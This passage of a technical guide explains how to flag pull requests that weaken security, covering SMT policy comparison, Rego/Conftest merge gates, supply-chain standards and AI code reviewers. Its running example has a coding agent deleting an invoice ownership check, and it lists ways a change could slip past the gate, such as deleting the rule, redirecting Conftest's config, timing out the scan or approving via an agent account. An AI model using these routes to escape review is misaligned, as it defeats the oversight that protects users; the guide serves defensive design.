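permit (principal, action == Action::"readInvoice", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };
```

To let accountants in, a developer widens the condition:

```text
permit (principal, action == Action::"readInvoice", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal ||
       resource.owner.accountant == principal };
```

The edit adds access if the new policy allows a request that the old one refuses. The old policy allows only the owner, and the new one also allows the owner's accountant, so any new access must belong to an accountant who isn't the owner. If Ann owns invoice 1001 and Bo is her accountant, the old policy refuses Bo's request for it and the new one allows it, so the edit adds access.

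Now suppose somebody tidies the new policy by splitting it in two:

```text
permit (principal, action == Action::"readInvoice", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };

permit (principal, action == Action::"readInvoice", resource)
when { resource.owner.accountant == principal };
```

This time, the rewrite would give new access only to a caller who is the owner or the accountant and is also neither of them. No such caller can exist, so no one gains access, even though the diff removes part of a permission condition.

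A program called an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") does this reasoning automatically. It provisionally marks each basic comparison in the formula as true or false so that the whole formula is true. Specialised procedures for text, numbers and sets then look for values that fit those marks. If no values fit, the solver rules out that combination and tries another. It ends with either a concrete request or a proof that none exists. Its answer covers all possible callers and invoices, including those of customers who haven't signed up yet, whereas a test suite checks one pair at a time.

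A single example can mislead a reviewer, though. Suppose an agent deletes the ownership condition. Bo gains access under that version too, so the solver might return Bo's request, and a reviewer who expected accountants to gain access might approve the change. The team can avoid this by writing down the intended policy, "owner or accountant", and comparing the agent's version with that, so that any request the solver finds is one nobody meant to allow.

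### Zelkova and CheckNoNewAccess

AWS built this comparison for its own policy language in a tool called Zelkova. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, illustrate it with a university course. One policy lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Another lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. As formulas, these become:

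```text
X = (student and exam) or (assistant and (exam or answers))
Y = (anything in the folder) and not (student and answers)
```

Zelkova confirms that Y allows every request that X allows, but Y also allows requests that X does not. Under Y, students can read the class roster, and someone from outside the university can read the answers because the exception covers only students.

Small differences in wording can have large effects. In another of their examples, a policy accepts messages to a queue only if the source equals a named topic. Adding the prefix `ForAllValues` to that condition makes it apply only when the request states a source, so anyone can send messages by leaving the source out. A text search for the topic's name would miss this change because the name appears in both versions.

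Patterns with wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Real policies are usually much easier. On a million randomly selected questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or the policy uses a feature it can't handle, and a merge gate should then flag the change.

AWS has offered customers a comparison of this type since November 2023. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* describes an operation that takes an existing policy, a new policy and the policy type, and checks whether the new policy allows anything the existing one doesn't. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the existing policy lets people start and stop virtual servers only if the server's owner tag matches their user name. The new policy drops that condition, and the check returns FAIL. The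 check doesn't require anything to be running, so a team can use it before deploying the policy.

The same AWS post describes a pull request pipeline that runs the check and reports any failure in a comment. The "existing" policy in this pipeline is a reference policy that sets the most access any policy may give. This is less strict than comparing with the base branch, because a series of pull requests can each add access without exceeding the limit. Comparing with the base branch catches every addition, including the planned one for accountants. A team can run both comparisons.

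AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* suggests automatically approving policies that pass the check and inspecting the others more closely. When someone edits a policy in AWS's web console, the check also highlights the statement that grants new access, according to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*. AWS charges for each check. Huawei Cloud's *Checking Whether a Policy Has New Access* documents a similar operation.

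### Rewrites that take access away

A check for new access passes if a change only removes access, even if the change locks out people who need it. Running the formula in both directions gives a fuller answer:

| Does the new policy allow something the old one refused? | Does the old policy allow something the new one refuses? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
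| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

A security flag should cover "incomparable" as well as "more permissive", because both include new access.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a June 2025 post, describes an open-source tool that reports these four results. In its example, users of a photo-sharing site can view their own photos and any public PNG or JPEG file. A developer splits the single rule into three: owners can view their photos, everyone can view image files, and nobody can view private files. The tool reports that the new version is "less permissive", although the three rules read like the original. The `forbid` rule overrides the owners' `permit`, so people can no longer see their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition into the rule for image files fixes this, and the tool then reports that the policies are equivalent.

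### Policies that depend on each other

Comparing one policy with its previous version can also mislead if several policies decide a request together. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a role called Ace in one AWS account that wants to read a storage bucket called Photo in another. The bucket's policy can grant access to Ace's whole account, and the policy attached to Ace can then pass that access on to Ace. AWS allows the request only if both policies are present.

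Suppose a pull request adds the policy attached to Ace. Ace gains access only if the bucket's policy already trusts the account, but a comparison of Ace's policy alone reports new access in every case. Checking the two policies separately and requiring both to allow access doesn't work either, because the bucket's policy doesn't name Ace.

Barnett and colleagues built an analyser that models how the policies combine. They tested it against AWS's real authorisation software on about 1,500 combinations, and the results matched every time. The analyser answered 99% of a million requests within 349 milliseconds. One team at Amazon uses it to check proposed changes to organisation-wide limits before applying them, looking for access that should never exist and for needed permissions that the change would remove.

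### Why the answer is exact for Cedar and approximate for Python

Cedar's designers left out features that would make policies hard to analyse, such as general loops. Cutler and colleagues show that their translation of policies into formulas is sound (if the solver finds no difference between two policies, there is none) and complete (any difference it finds is real). The translation is also decidable, so a solver can in principle always reach an answer. On the policies they tested, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

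In Cedar, one team can belong to another, but two teams can't belong to each other. If the solver comparing the old and new policies isn't given that rule, it may consider two teams that contain each other and report a difference that could never occur. Stating the rule for all possible teams makes the problem undecidable, so the solver may never finish. A policy can refer to only a limited number of teams and other objects, so Cedar's designers state the rule for those alone.

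AWS has since proved the translation correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The evidence that the Lean model matches the software that makes real decisions comes from testing. Cutler and colleagues ran both on random inputs and compared the results, which uncovered nearly two dozen bugs during the project.

Python has none of Cedar's restrictions, and no program can decide in every case whether two pieces of general code behave the same. An analyser has to simplify. Suppose a developer adds a preview mode to the delete function's callers:

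```python
if not preview:
    require_admin(user)
show_summary(number)
if not preview:
    delete_invoice(number)
```

The control flow graph contains a path that skips the check and then deletes the invoice. No request can follow that path, because `preview` has the same value both times it is tested, but a simple analyser will report a loss of protection. A better analyser could track `preview`, but another developer could write a condition that it doesn't track.

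Moving the permission rules into Cedar doesn't remove this problem completely. The application still has to request a decision from Cedar before it returns an invoice. If an agent deletes that call, the policy files stay the same and the comparison result is still "equivalent". The team therefore also needs the path analysis to confirm that every route to an invoice still makes the call. This is easier than before because the analyser has to recognise only one function.

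Access also depends on the data behind a policy. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), two equivalent sets of policies authorise the same requests given the same stored data. A pull request that adds every customer to the administrators' team changes access without changing the policy. Cedar also ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation, so a `forbid` rule that refers to a missing attribute may block nobody. A separate validator can catch most such errors if the team describes its data in a schema.

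### Validation and logging

Pattern Traversal Flow Analysis can follow any yes-or-no property of a path, so in principle it extends beyond privileges. However, Barrak and colleagues measured only privileges, so their results don't show how well it would work for other protections.

Logging fits the definition quite well. For an invoice endpoint, the property is that every path to the statement returning an invoice passes through `audit_log.write`. Deleting the audit line is then a loss of protection, even though the tests still pass. But the analyser checks only that the call happens. If a change removes the user's identity from the record, or a filter later discards 99 records in 100, the property still holds.

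Validation is harder because it concerns a value as well as a path. A function could call `parse_invoice_id` on one number and send a different one to the database. The team would need to run taint analysis on both versions and look for a route from the web address to the database that was clean before and isn't now. *Change-Based Approaches for Static Taint Analyses* (Cloutier, 2018) covers this combination of taint analysis and code changes.

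The team can compare some validation rules exactly. If `parse_invoice_id` relies on a regular expression, the team can check whether the new pattern accepts any text that the old one rejected. This is the new-access formula with text in place of requests. For example, changing `^[0-9]+$` to `^[0-9]+` makes the pattern accept `7x`, which it previously rejected. Zelkova includes a solver that handles such comparisons by turning each pattern into a finite-state machine, a simple device that reads one character at a time. This works for basic patterns, but many programming languages add features that a finite-state machine can't represent, such as references back to earlier matches.

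## Policy-as-code gates that make the review mandatory

Path rules, analysers and before-and-after comparisons produce separate results. A merge gate has to combine them into one decision about a pull request: let it through, hold it until a named team has reviewed it, or block it. With policy as code, a team writes the rules for that decision in a machine-readable language and keeps them under version control, and a program evaluates them automatically.

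Open Policy Agent is an open-source program that evaluates such rules. Its *Policy Language* describes Rego, the program's language for testing structured data such as configuration files. Conftest is a command-line tool that runs Rego rules on files and reports which rules they break.

### Collecting the signals

When someone opens a pull request, a job gathers the facts into one document. For the agent's original invoice diff, it looks like this:

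```json
{
  "author": "invoice-agent",
  "changed_paths": ["billing/invoices.py"],
  "findings": [{"rule": "owner-check-removed",
                "path": "billing/invoices.py"}],
  "scan_finished": true,
  "old": {"audit_log": true, "session_minutes": 30,
          "permissions": ["invoice:read"]},
  "new": {"audit_log": true, "session_minutes": 30,
          "permissions": ["invoice:read"]},
  "approved_by": []
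}
```

The finding comes from a rule that looks for deleted ownership checks. `old` and `new` hold the application's settings on the base branch and in the proposed version. `approved_by` lists the teams with a member who has approved the current commit. A company that keeps its access rules in AWS could add the result of CheckNoNewAccess as another field.

### A policy for three settings

This policy requires a security review when a pull request turns off audit logging, lengthens sessions or adds a wildcard to a permission:

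```rego
package main

security_approved if "security" in input.approved_by

deny_audit_off contains {"msg": "Turns off audit logging",
                         "team": "security"} if {
  input.old.audit_log
  not input.new.audit_log
  not security_approved
}

deny_longer_session contains {"msg": "Lengthens sessions",
                              "team": "security"} if {
  input.new.session_minutes > input.old.session_minutes
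  not security_approved
}

deny_new_wildcard contains {"msg": "Adds a wildcard permission",
                            "team": "security"} if {
  some permission in input.new.permissions
  contains(permission, "*")
  not permission in input.old.permissions
  not security_approved
}
```

A Rego rule applies only if every line in its body holds. Rules that share a name are joined by "or", and each one that applies adds its message to a set. Conftest counts everything in a set whose name starts with `deny` as a failure and exits with code 1, which fails the check and blocks the merge. A script can read the `team` field from Conftest's JSON output and request the right reviewers.

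The line `not security_approved` makes each rule require a review instead of blocking the merge outright. The job reruns whenever someone submits a review, and the rules stop applying once a member of the security team has approved. If the list of approvals is missing, `security_approved` has no value and the merge stays blocked.

A rule without that line blocks the change whoever approves it. This one uses the author's identity to keep agents from editing the review rules:

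```rego
known_person if input.author in data.people

deny_policy_edit contains {"msg": "Only people may edit the rules"} if {
  some path in input.changed_paths
  startswith(path, "policy/")
  not known_person
}
```

`data.people` comes from a separate file of staff accounts. A colleague missing from the file is blocked and will soon report the problem. A list of agents would be shorter, but a new agent would have unrestricted access until somebody added it.

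### Why the policy needs the old value

Suppose the team had only the new settings and chose to flag any session longer than 60 minutes. That rule gives the wrong answer in three of these four cases:

| Old session | New session | Comparison | Limit of 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | Review | Pass |
| 30 minutes | 30 days | Review | Review |
| 120 minutes | 90 minutes | Pass | Review |
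| 120 minutes | 120 minutes | Pass | Review |

The last row is the most annoying in practice, because every pull request would need a security review until somebody shortened the session. A fixed limit is still useful alongside the comparison, because reviewers could approve small increases one at a time that add up to a month-long session.

Conftest can load the old and new files together. Its *Options* documentation describes a `--combine` flag that puts several files into one list, each with its path and contents. The job can save the base branch's settings in one folder and the proposed settings in another, so that rules can look up both.

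The wildcard rule is cruder than a real comparison of permissions. It flags a change from `*` to `invoice:*`, even though that change reduces access, because the old list doesn't contain the exact text `invoice:*`.

### Settings that disappear

A rule that catches a change to a setting can miss the setting's deletion. In Rego, a reference to a missing value is undefined, and so is any comparison that uses it. If the audit rule tested `input.new.audit_log == false`, an agent could delete the line from the settings file and the rule wouldn't apply. The policy instead uses `not input.new.audit_log`, which holds when the value is either false or missing, according to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Reference*.

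The session rule does have this fault. If a pull request deletes `session_minutes` and the application's built-in default is 30 days (43,200 minutes), sessions become much longer without a flag. The repair is to supply the default, using a function that Styra's *Rego Keyword* shows in its examples:

```rego
  before := object.get(input.old, "session_minutes", 43200)
  after := object.get(input.new, "session_minutes", 43200)
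  after > before
```

The wildcard rule should treat a missing old list as empty in the same way. If a rule uses Rego's `sprintf` function to put the author's name in its message, a missing name disables the whole rule by leaving it without a result. Open Policy Agent recommends a newer form of text template that prints `<undefined>` in place of the missing value.

Tests can catch these faults before the policy goes into use. `conftest verify` runs tests written in Rego, such as this one for the deleted line:

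```rego
test_deleted_audit_setting if {
  count(deny_audit_off) > 0 with input as {
    "old": {"audit_log": true}, "new": {}
  }
}
```

The `count` matters because Rego treats an empty set as true. A test containing only `deny_audit_off with input as ...` would therefore pass even if the rule never applied. One of the sample tests in Conftest's documentation has this weakness.

### The invoice diff

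None of the three settings rules applies to the agent's invoice diff, because the settings are the same in both versions. It needs a rule that combines a path with a finding:

```rego
deny_owner_check contains {"msg": "Removes an ownership check",
                           "team": "security"} if {
  some finding in input.findings
  finding.rule == "owner-check-removed"
  startswith(finding.path, "billing/")
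  not security_approved
}
```

Open Policy Agent looks for a finding that satisfies every line. The finding has the right rule name, its path starts with `billing/`, and nobody from the security team has approved, so Conftest reports "Removes an ownership check" and the merge gate holds the pull request. A security reviewer asks for changes, and the agent submits the version for owners and their accountants. That version also replaces the old condition, so the rule applies again, but this time the reviewer approves and the check passes.

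The rule tests the path of the finding. If it tested `changed_paths` separately, a pull request that edited the invoice layout and removed an `owner_id` line from a sample-data script would satisfy both conditions by accident.

Requiring both signals reduces false positives, but it also misses some harmful changes that either signal would catch:

| Change | Path in `billing/` | Finding | Both | Either |
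|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the ownership check from `billing/invoices.py` | Yes | Yes | Flagged | Flagged |
| Delete the same check after it has moved to `shared/access.py` | No | Yes | Missed | Flagged |
| Add a currency field to `billing/invoices.py` (harmless) | Yes | No | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Remove `owner_id` from a sample-data script (harmless) | No | Yes | Not flagged | Flagged |

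A sensible policy uses both file paths and findings to decide which changes need review. It can require review for every change to a small folder such as `auth/`, but only for changes with a finding in a large folder such as `billing/`. Findings from a check that is rarely wrong can require review anywhere in the code.

GitHub's required reviewer rule can't combine these, so the policy job has to verify the approvals itself and report the result as a required status check.

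### Warnings and blocks

Conftest also supports `warn` rules, which print a message without failing the check, so a team can try out a rule before enforcing it. The team can call the invoice rule `warn_owner_check` for a few weeks, look at which pull requests the rule would have held, and rename it so that it can fail the check once the results look reasonable. With the `--fail-on-warn` flag, Conftest exits with code 1 for warnings alone and 2 for any failure, so the pipeline can treat them differently.

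Warnings only help if people act on them, and Lulla and colleagues' figures suggest that they often don't. But if a check blocks changes, people may learn to work around it. The *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026), a set of criteria from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), warns that approvers who get used to failing checks may overlook real security problems. It recommends against making optional checks a pass-or-fail condition that approvers will be tempted to bypass. An advisory rule should therefore leave a comment on the pull request rather than show a failed check.

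### When a scanner fails

An empty list of findings can mean that the scanner found nothing, or that it crashed before it wrote anything. The input needs a separate record of whether the scan finished, and the policy needs a rule for when it didn't:

```rego
deny_unfinished_scan contains {"msg": "The scan did not finish",
                               "team": "security"} if {
  not input.scan_finished
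  not security_approved
}
```

When a scan fails or times out, the gate sends the pull request to the security team for review. If the gate let it merge instead, anyone could avoid the scan by making it time out, perhaps by adding an enormous generated file. Blocking it outright would stop all merges during a scanner outage, including the fix for the scanner. If the job retries once and the scan still fails on 1% of 300 daily pull requests, the security team gets three extra reviews a day.

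When a policy uses a Conftest function to parse a settings file, Conftest recommends adding the `--show-builtin-errors` flag so that parsing errors appear. Without the flag, a file that Conftest can't read may look like one that breaks no rules.

Required checks can also fail to complete because their jobs never start. In GitHub's *Repository Rules GA Feedback*, a user describes this happening after limiting workflows to certain paths. It is safer to start the policy job on every pull request and have it check whether any rules apply.

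### Commits that arrive after approval

Suppose the security team approves the correct accountant feature, and an hour later the agent pushes another commit to fix a failing test. If that commit deletes the ownership condition and the old approval still counts, the change can merge without anyone on the team seeing it.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for protecting software from tampering between author and user. SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2, which added a "Source Track" covering how people write, review and manage source code. At its highest level, SLSA's *Source* requires review of the final revision, including any changes made during the review. An earlier SLSA draft acknowledged that dismissing approvals causes substantial friction, and let teams accept the risk instead.

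GitHub has one setting that dismisses approvals when new commits arrive and another that requires approval of the most recent push. Minder's *Branch Protection Rules* explains that this approval must come from someone other than the person who pushed. Otherwise, a reviewer could add a commit to the agent's branch and then approve their own work. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes a setting that limits who may dismiss a review, so a team can stop the author's colleagues from dismissing a security reviewer's objection.

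An approval can also go out of date when the base branch changes. Suppose both the API route and `delete_invoice` call `require_admin`. One pull request removes the call from the route because the function makes it, and another removes it from the function because the route makes it. Each is harmless alone, so comparing each one with the same base branch shows no loss of protection. After both merge, any customer can delete invoices through the API.

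The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* standard requires branches to be up to date before merging. If two pull requests are open, the second to merge would have to run its checks again on top of the first. This becomes difficult on a busy branch. In an example from SLSA's *Source*, 60 merges an hour leave about one minute to produce and review a new diff before it is stale. SLSA describes collecting approved changes on a buffer branch and merging them as a group.

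### Exceptions with an owner and an expiry date

The must-call rule for ownership checks flags the harmless nightly job that sends payment reminders. The team could record an exception:

```yaml
exceptions:
  - rule: "missing-owner-check"
    path: "jobs/send_reminders.py"
    owner: "dana"
    reason: "Runs at night with no user involved"
    expires: "2027-03-01T00:00:00Z"
```

Conftest's *Exceptions* describes a built-in mechanism that exempts an input from named rules and counts exemptions separately in the output. It has no fields for an owner or an expiry date. Here the input is a whole pull request, so exempting it because of the reminder job would also exempt an unsafe endpoint in the same pull request. The policy can instead test each finding:

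```rego
excepted(finding) if {
  some e in data.exceptions
  e.rule == finding.rule
  e.path == finding.path
  e.owner in data.people
  time.now_ns() < time.parse_rfc3339_ns(e.expires)
}
```

The rule for missing ownership checks then includes the line `not excepted(finding)`. The exception ends on its expiry date, or earlier if Dana leaves and is no longer on the list of people. If the date is mistyped, the exception does not apply.

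Expiry dates on exceptions don't work for rules that compare old and new values. If an exception lets a developer raise the session lifetime to 30 days until March, the lifetime in the base branch is still 30 days in April. The old and new values are then equal, so no rule applies. To restore the shorter lifetime, the team needs a scheduled check of the current setting or a reminder to the exception's owner.

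The person asking for an exception shouldn't be able to grant it. Conftest's example exempts any deployment named `can-run-as-root`, but whoever writes a deployment also chooses its name. In a similar example from SLSA, a company exempts documentation from review by ignoring files that end in `.md`, and an attacker submits a malicious program called `help.md`. SLSA's solution is to remove such exceptions. For teams that need them, the developer artis3n describes a reasonable process: the requesting team files a ticket with a short justification, the security team approves it, and a pull request adds the exemption to the policy repository.

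### Emergency merges

If the invoice service is down at three in the morning, waiting for the security team may do more harm than deploying an unreviewed repair. OpenSSF's baseline allows for this by requiring checks to pass "or be manually bypassed". Giving a few named people the power to bypass the gate is better than turning it off, because the rules stay in force for everybody else.

SLSA describes a case in which an administrator removes branch protection, pushes a change and restores the protection to hide what they did. Under SLSA's Source Track, a merge made while a control is off ends that control's continuous record, which must restart from a later revision. Google's *Security Recommendations* advises applying the protection rules to administrators too.

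A bypass should automatically open a review task for the security team, with the diff, the name of the person who used the bypass and a deadline such as the next working day. The team must compare the code with the last version before the emergency, because once the emergency fix has merged, any code it weakened is part of the base branch and later comparisons with that branch won't flag it.

### Keeping the gate out of the pull request's reach

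Conftest's sample job for GitHub checks out the pull request's code and reads the policy folder from that same copy. A pull request that breaks the `deny_owner_check` rule would therefore pass if it also deleted the rule. The job should take its rules from the base branch or a separate repository.

Conftest reads a file called `conftest.toml` from its working directory, which can change where it looks for rules. A pull request could add a version of this file that points to rules that would let its changes through. To prevent this, the job should set the policy folder and namespace with command-line options, which take priority over the file, and run Conftest outside the pull request's copy of the code.

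The author could also edit the workflow file that starts the job. GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers can require a workflow across their organisation and load its file from a chosen branch, tag or commit, so an edit in the pull request has no effect.

Running a pull request's code is riskier than reading it, because a test could read the pipeline's passwords or overwrite the scanner's findings with an empty list. OpenSSF requires pipelines to keep untrusted code away from privileged credentials. The team should run the tests in one job, the scanner in another, and the policy in a third that never executes the pull request's code. GitHub Agentic Workflows similarly separates the agent from the job that opens its pull requests. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the agent has no secrets and only read access to GitHub.

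Text from the pull request is untrusted as well. OpenSSF requires pipelines to sanitise untrusted metadata such as branch names and titles, because a script that pastes a title into a command could run the title as code. The author's identity should come from the account that opened the pull request, since anyone can type any name into a Git commit.

Changes to the gate itself need review, so the security-sensitive region should include the policy, its list of people, its exceptions, the workflow files and CODEOWNERS.

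Coding agents give developers a way around the rule that authors can't approve their own changes. A developer can tell an agent what to write, let the agent's account open the pull request, and then approve it from their own account. SLSA lists the same threat, in which someone who controls both a robot account and a personal account approves their own code. Its suggested remedies are to bar robots from contributing or reviewing, or to require more human reviewers when a robot is involved. A policy can enforce the second remedy by requiring two human approvals whenever the author isn't on the list of people.

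### What the standards require

SLSA's Source Track has four levels, and OpenSSF's baseline, in its August 2026 version, has three. They cover much of this design but differ on human review:

| Control | SLSA Source Track | OpenSSF baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Direct changes to the main branch | Two-person review of every change at Level 4 | Blocked from Level 1 |
| Automatic checks | Level 3 enforces controls that the organisation chooses | Level 2 requires checks to pass or a person to bypass them |
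| Scan for security weaknesses | Optional | Level 3 blocks changes that break a documented policy, with declared exceptions |
| Human review | Two trusted people at Level 4 | One person other than the author at Level 3 |
| Changes after approval | Level 4 requires review of the final revision | No separate requirement |
| Review by a specialist | Optional | Not required |

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so a pull request written by an agent needs two human reviewers unless the organisation has granted that agent an exception. But under OpenSSF's wording, one approval from the developer who instructed the agent could be enough.

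Software that checks compliance may also miss this. SLSA's mapping for its GitHub tool, based on a 2025 draft, treats five settings as meeting the two-person requirement: pull requests, at least one approval, dismissal of stale approvals, review by code owners, and approval of the latest push. If an agent opens the pull request, all five can be on even though only one person has looked at the change.

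Neither SLSA nor UKHSA requires a security specialist to review security-sensitive code. SLSA says reviews should cover security-relevant properties, but expert review is optional. UKHSA requires code scanning results but makes review by code owners optional. A company could meet all three standards and still let two developers with no security training approve the deleted ownership check. SLSA also states that it doesn't address reviewers who approve changes without reading them.

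## Statistical models and AI reviewers that classify changes

A merge gate acts on predefined signals, such as a protected path, a required function call or a setting to compare. A trained model can also flag a change that no rule describes. The first such models estimated a commit's risk from its size, author and wording. Current AI reviewers use a language model that reads the pull request, searches the repository and explains what might be wrong.

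### Predicting risky commits

To train a model, researchers need examples of commits that introduced vulnerabilities, but security records usually name only the commit that fixed one. In *VCCFinder*, Perl, Dechand and colleagues (2015) worked backwards from the fixes for 718 known vulnerabilities in 66 C and C++ projects. For each fix, they found the earlier commits that had last changed the lines it deleted and the lines around any code it inserted. They identified the commit responsible for most of those lines as the one that introduced the vulnerability. They checked 96 of these identified commits by hand and found three mistakes.

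Their model splits a commit's text into words and adds measurements, such as the number of added lines and the author's share of the project's commits. It learns a weight for each word and each range of a measurement, then flags a new commit if the weights that apply to it add up to more than a threshold. Commits that contributed to a vulnerability added 306 lines on average, against 72 for the rest. The number of deleted lines separated the two groups much less well, so a model like this would probably rate the two-line deletion from the invoice endpoint as low risk.

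Perl and colleagues trained the model on commits up to 2010 and tested it on those from 2011 to 2014. At one threshold, it caught 53 of the vulnerable commits (24%) and wrongly flagged 36 others. Flawfinder wrongly flagged 5,460 at the same recall.

Riom, Sawadogo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the VCCFinder approach for the identification of vulnerability-contributing commits*, tried to repeat this and couldn't. The original paper left out details they needed, and the data they received from its authors didn't match the published description. The precision of their own version depended on how they treated ordinary commits, which neither introduced nor fixed a known vulnerability:

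| Use of ordinary commits | Correct flags | False flags | Precision at 24% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out completely | 61 | 5 | 92% |
| Included in training and testing | 61 | 695 | 8% |
| Included in testing only | 61 | 3,145 | 2% |

A team has to run a model on ordinary commits too, because it doesn't know in advance which ones they are. Suppose the model catches 80% of vulnerable commits and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If vulnerable and safe commits are equally common, eight out of nine flags are correct. The Linux kernel has about 217 safe commits for every vulnerable one, and at that ratio fewer than one in 25 flags is correct.

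Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, measured this effect on eight models, using more than a million commits from Linux and the video software FFmpeg. They scored each model by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of commits. On Linux, the average score fell from 0.805 to 0.016 when they included ordinary commits. The model that did best on the balanced test scored about 0.005, the same as a random ranking would. Common techniques for handling unbalanced data didn't help.

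More context helps a little. Ram, Xin and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Token and Path-based Representations of Code for Identifying Security-Relevant Commits*, trained neural networks to recognise security fixes in Java. With only the diff, their best F1 score was 77.6%, only slightly better than the 75.9% they would have scored by flagging every commit. The models for WordPress and MediaWiki had the same weakness. Using the whole of each changed class, before and after the commit, raised the score to 79.7%.

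### Risk scores at Meta and Prime Video

Large companies now use risk scores mainly to predict outages. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes Meta's move from a regression model to language models trained on diffs. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) explains how such a model scores a diff. The model is asked whether the diff could cause an outage and can answer only 0 or 1. The system combines the model's numerical scores for the two options into one risk score, rather than using the answer. A team can then set separate thresholds for a warning, an extra review and a block.

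*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026) found that, at Amazon's Prime Video, the complexity of the changed code predicted risk much better than the number of changed lines. This is encouraging for security flags because a dangerous change can be very short.

Meta also uses its score to decide which changes can skip human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that works through several stages:

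1. It excludes some changes outright. A change written by a person doesn't qualify if it touches code that requires additional reviews.
2. It compares the risk score with a threshold. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people pass, while trusted automated sources can get a limit of 50%.
3. A language model sorts each part of the change into safe categories, such as reformatting, or risky ones, such as an authentication bypass. RADAR accepts the change only if every part is safe and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
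4. Final automatic checks run before the change merges.

RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Much of this difference would exist even if its review did nothing, because the system selects the safest changes to begin with.

An outage score is also a poor substitute for a security score. After the agent deletes the ownership check, the invoice service still runs without errors while letting customers see each other's invoices. A security team could copy Meta's design, but it would need to train the model on changes that weakened protections.

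### What an AI reviewer reads

A language model can review a change without any training on the team's own history. Early tests gave models very little context. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models, one file at a time, on 534 files in which human reviewers had found a security defect. The models beat static analysers, but a single file doesn't give a model enough context to review the PDF endpoint if the original invoice endpoint is in another file.

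Current reviewers can look around. In tests by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, the model receives the diff, the commit message and a copy of the repository, with tools for searching and reading files. Most of the models also get instructions to start from the changed functions, follow the code that calls them and the code they call, and check whether the change breaks an assumption made elsewhere. On the PDF endpoint, a successful search might go like this:

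1. The diff sends a number from the web address to `db.get_invoice_or_404`.
2. The reviewer opens that function and sees that it returns any invoice that exists.
3. It searches for other callers and finds `get_invoice`, which compares the invoice's owner with the user.
4. It looks for middleware or a database rule that might make the same comparison for the new endpoint, and finds none.
5. It reports a missing ownership check and cites both endpoints.

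The third step is difficult because neither endpoint calls the other. Chen and colleagues ran a commercial coding agent twice on each of seven harmful pull requests, with unrestricted access to the repository. In four of the pull requests, the evidence was in unchanged parts of the edited files, and the agent identified three of the four flaws. In the other three, the evidence was in similar code elsewhere, with no direct call or import linking it to the change. The agent identified none of those flaws, although four of its six runs recommended blocking the change.

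Chen and colleagues' own reviewer, PRGuard, collects evidence in a more fixed order. Before any language model runs, an ordinary program gathers callers, called functions, code that uses the same values, and similar request handlers that have a guard. The model then describes the change without yet suggesting a flaw. A library of 21 known mechanisms, such as a guard that covers only some routes, helps PRGuard decide what else to retrieve. One model call proposes vulnerabilities, and another tests each against the code. PRGuard follows this order so that the model's first guess doesn't determine which evidence it receives.

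### How a finding becomes a label

An AI reviewer writes prose, but a merge gate needs structured data. The team can ask the reviewer to return each finding in a fixed format:

```json
{
  "rule": "ai-review",
  "path": "billing/pdf.py",
  "function": "get_invoice_pdf",
  "protection": "permission",
  "reason": "get_invoice checks the owner, but this endpoint doesn't",
  "confidence": "high"
}
```

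The policy can treat this like a static analyser's finding and require a security review. As with a scanner, it also needs a record of whether the review finished and which commit the reviewer examined.

PRGuard uses a fixed rule to choose its final verdict. The verdict is "block" if the second check confirms any vulnerability, "comment" if the evidence is incomplete, and "approve" otherwise. The model that writes the final explanation can't change the verdict.

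GitLab's *Automated MR Security Reviewer* describes a reviewer that the company is trying out on its main code base and some other projects. A review has four steps:

1. It gathers the diff, comments, linked issues and other details of the merge request.
2. It scans the project to learn how existing code handles authentication, validation and errors.
3. It looks for places where the change departs from those habits or bypasses existing security functions.
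4. It checks its findings again to remove false positives, then posts the rest in an internal note.

The second step is well suited to the PDF endpoint, because the endpoint lacks a check that the project normally makes when returning invoices. The reviewer can still miss protections outside the code it examined, such as a framework feature or a later step that removes private data. It also occasionally describes code that doesn't exist. GitLab therefore treats the findings as advice and tells staff not to merge, block or escalate a change because of them alone.

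In GitLab's system, one label shows that a review has started, and another replaces it when the review finishes. Neither label records a judgment of the change. While either is present, the automatic job doesn't start another review. If an agent pushes a commit after the first review, that commit isn't reviewed until someone removes the label or requests a review in a comment. In a merge gate, the review should rerun after every new commit.

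Addepar's open-source tool *RedFlag* produces output closer to the flags discussed so far. It runs on every pull request, posts a comment if the change needs review and can add the right reviewers. It can also examine all the changes in a planned release to help a security team decide what to test by hand. The team can edit the prompt, add context from the issue tracker Jira and evaluate RedFlag on its own examples. The default model dates from February 2024, so most teams should choose a newer one.

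### Removed and missing protections

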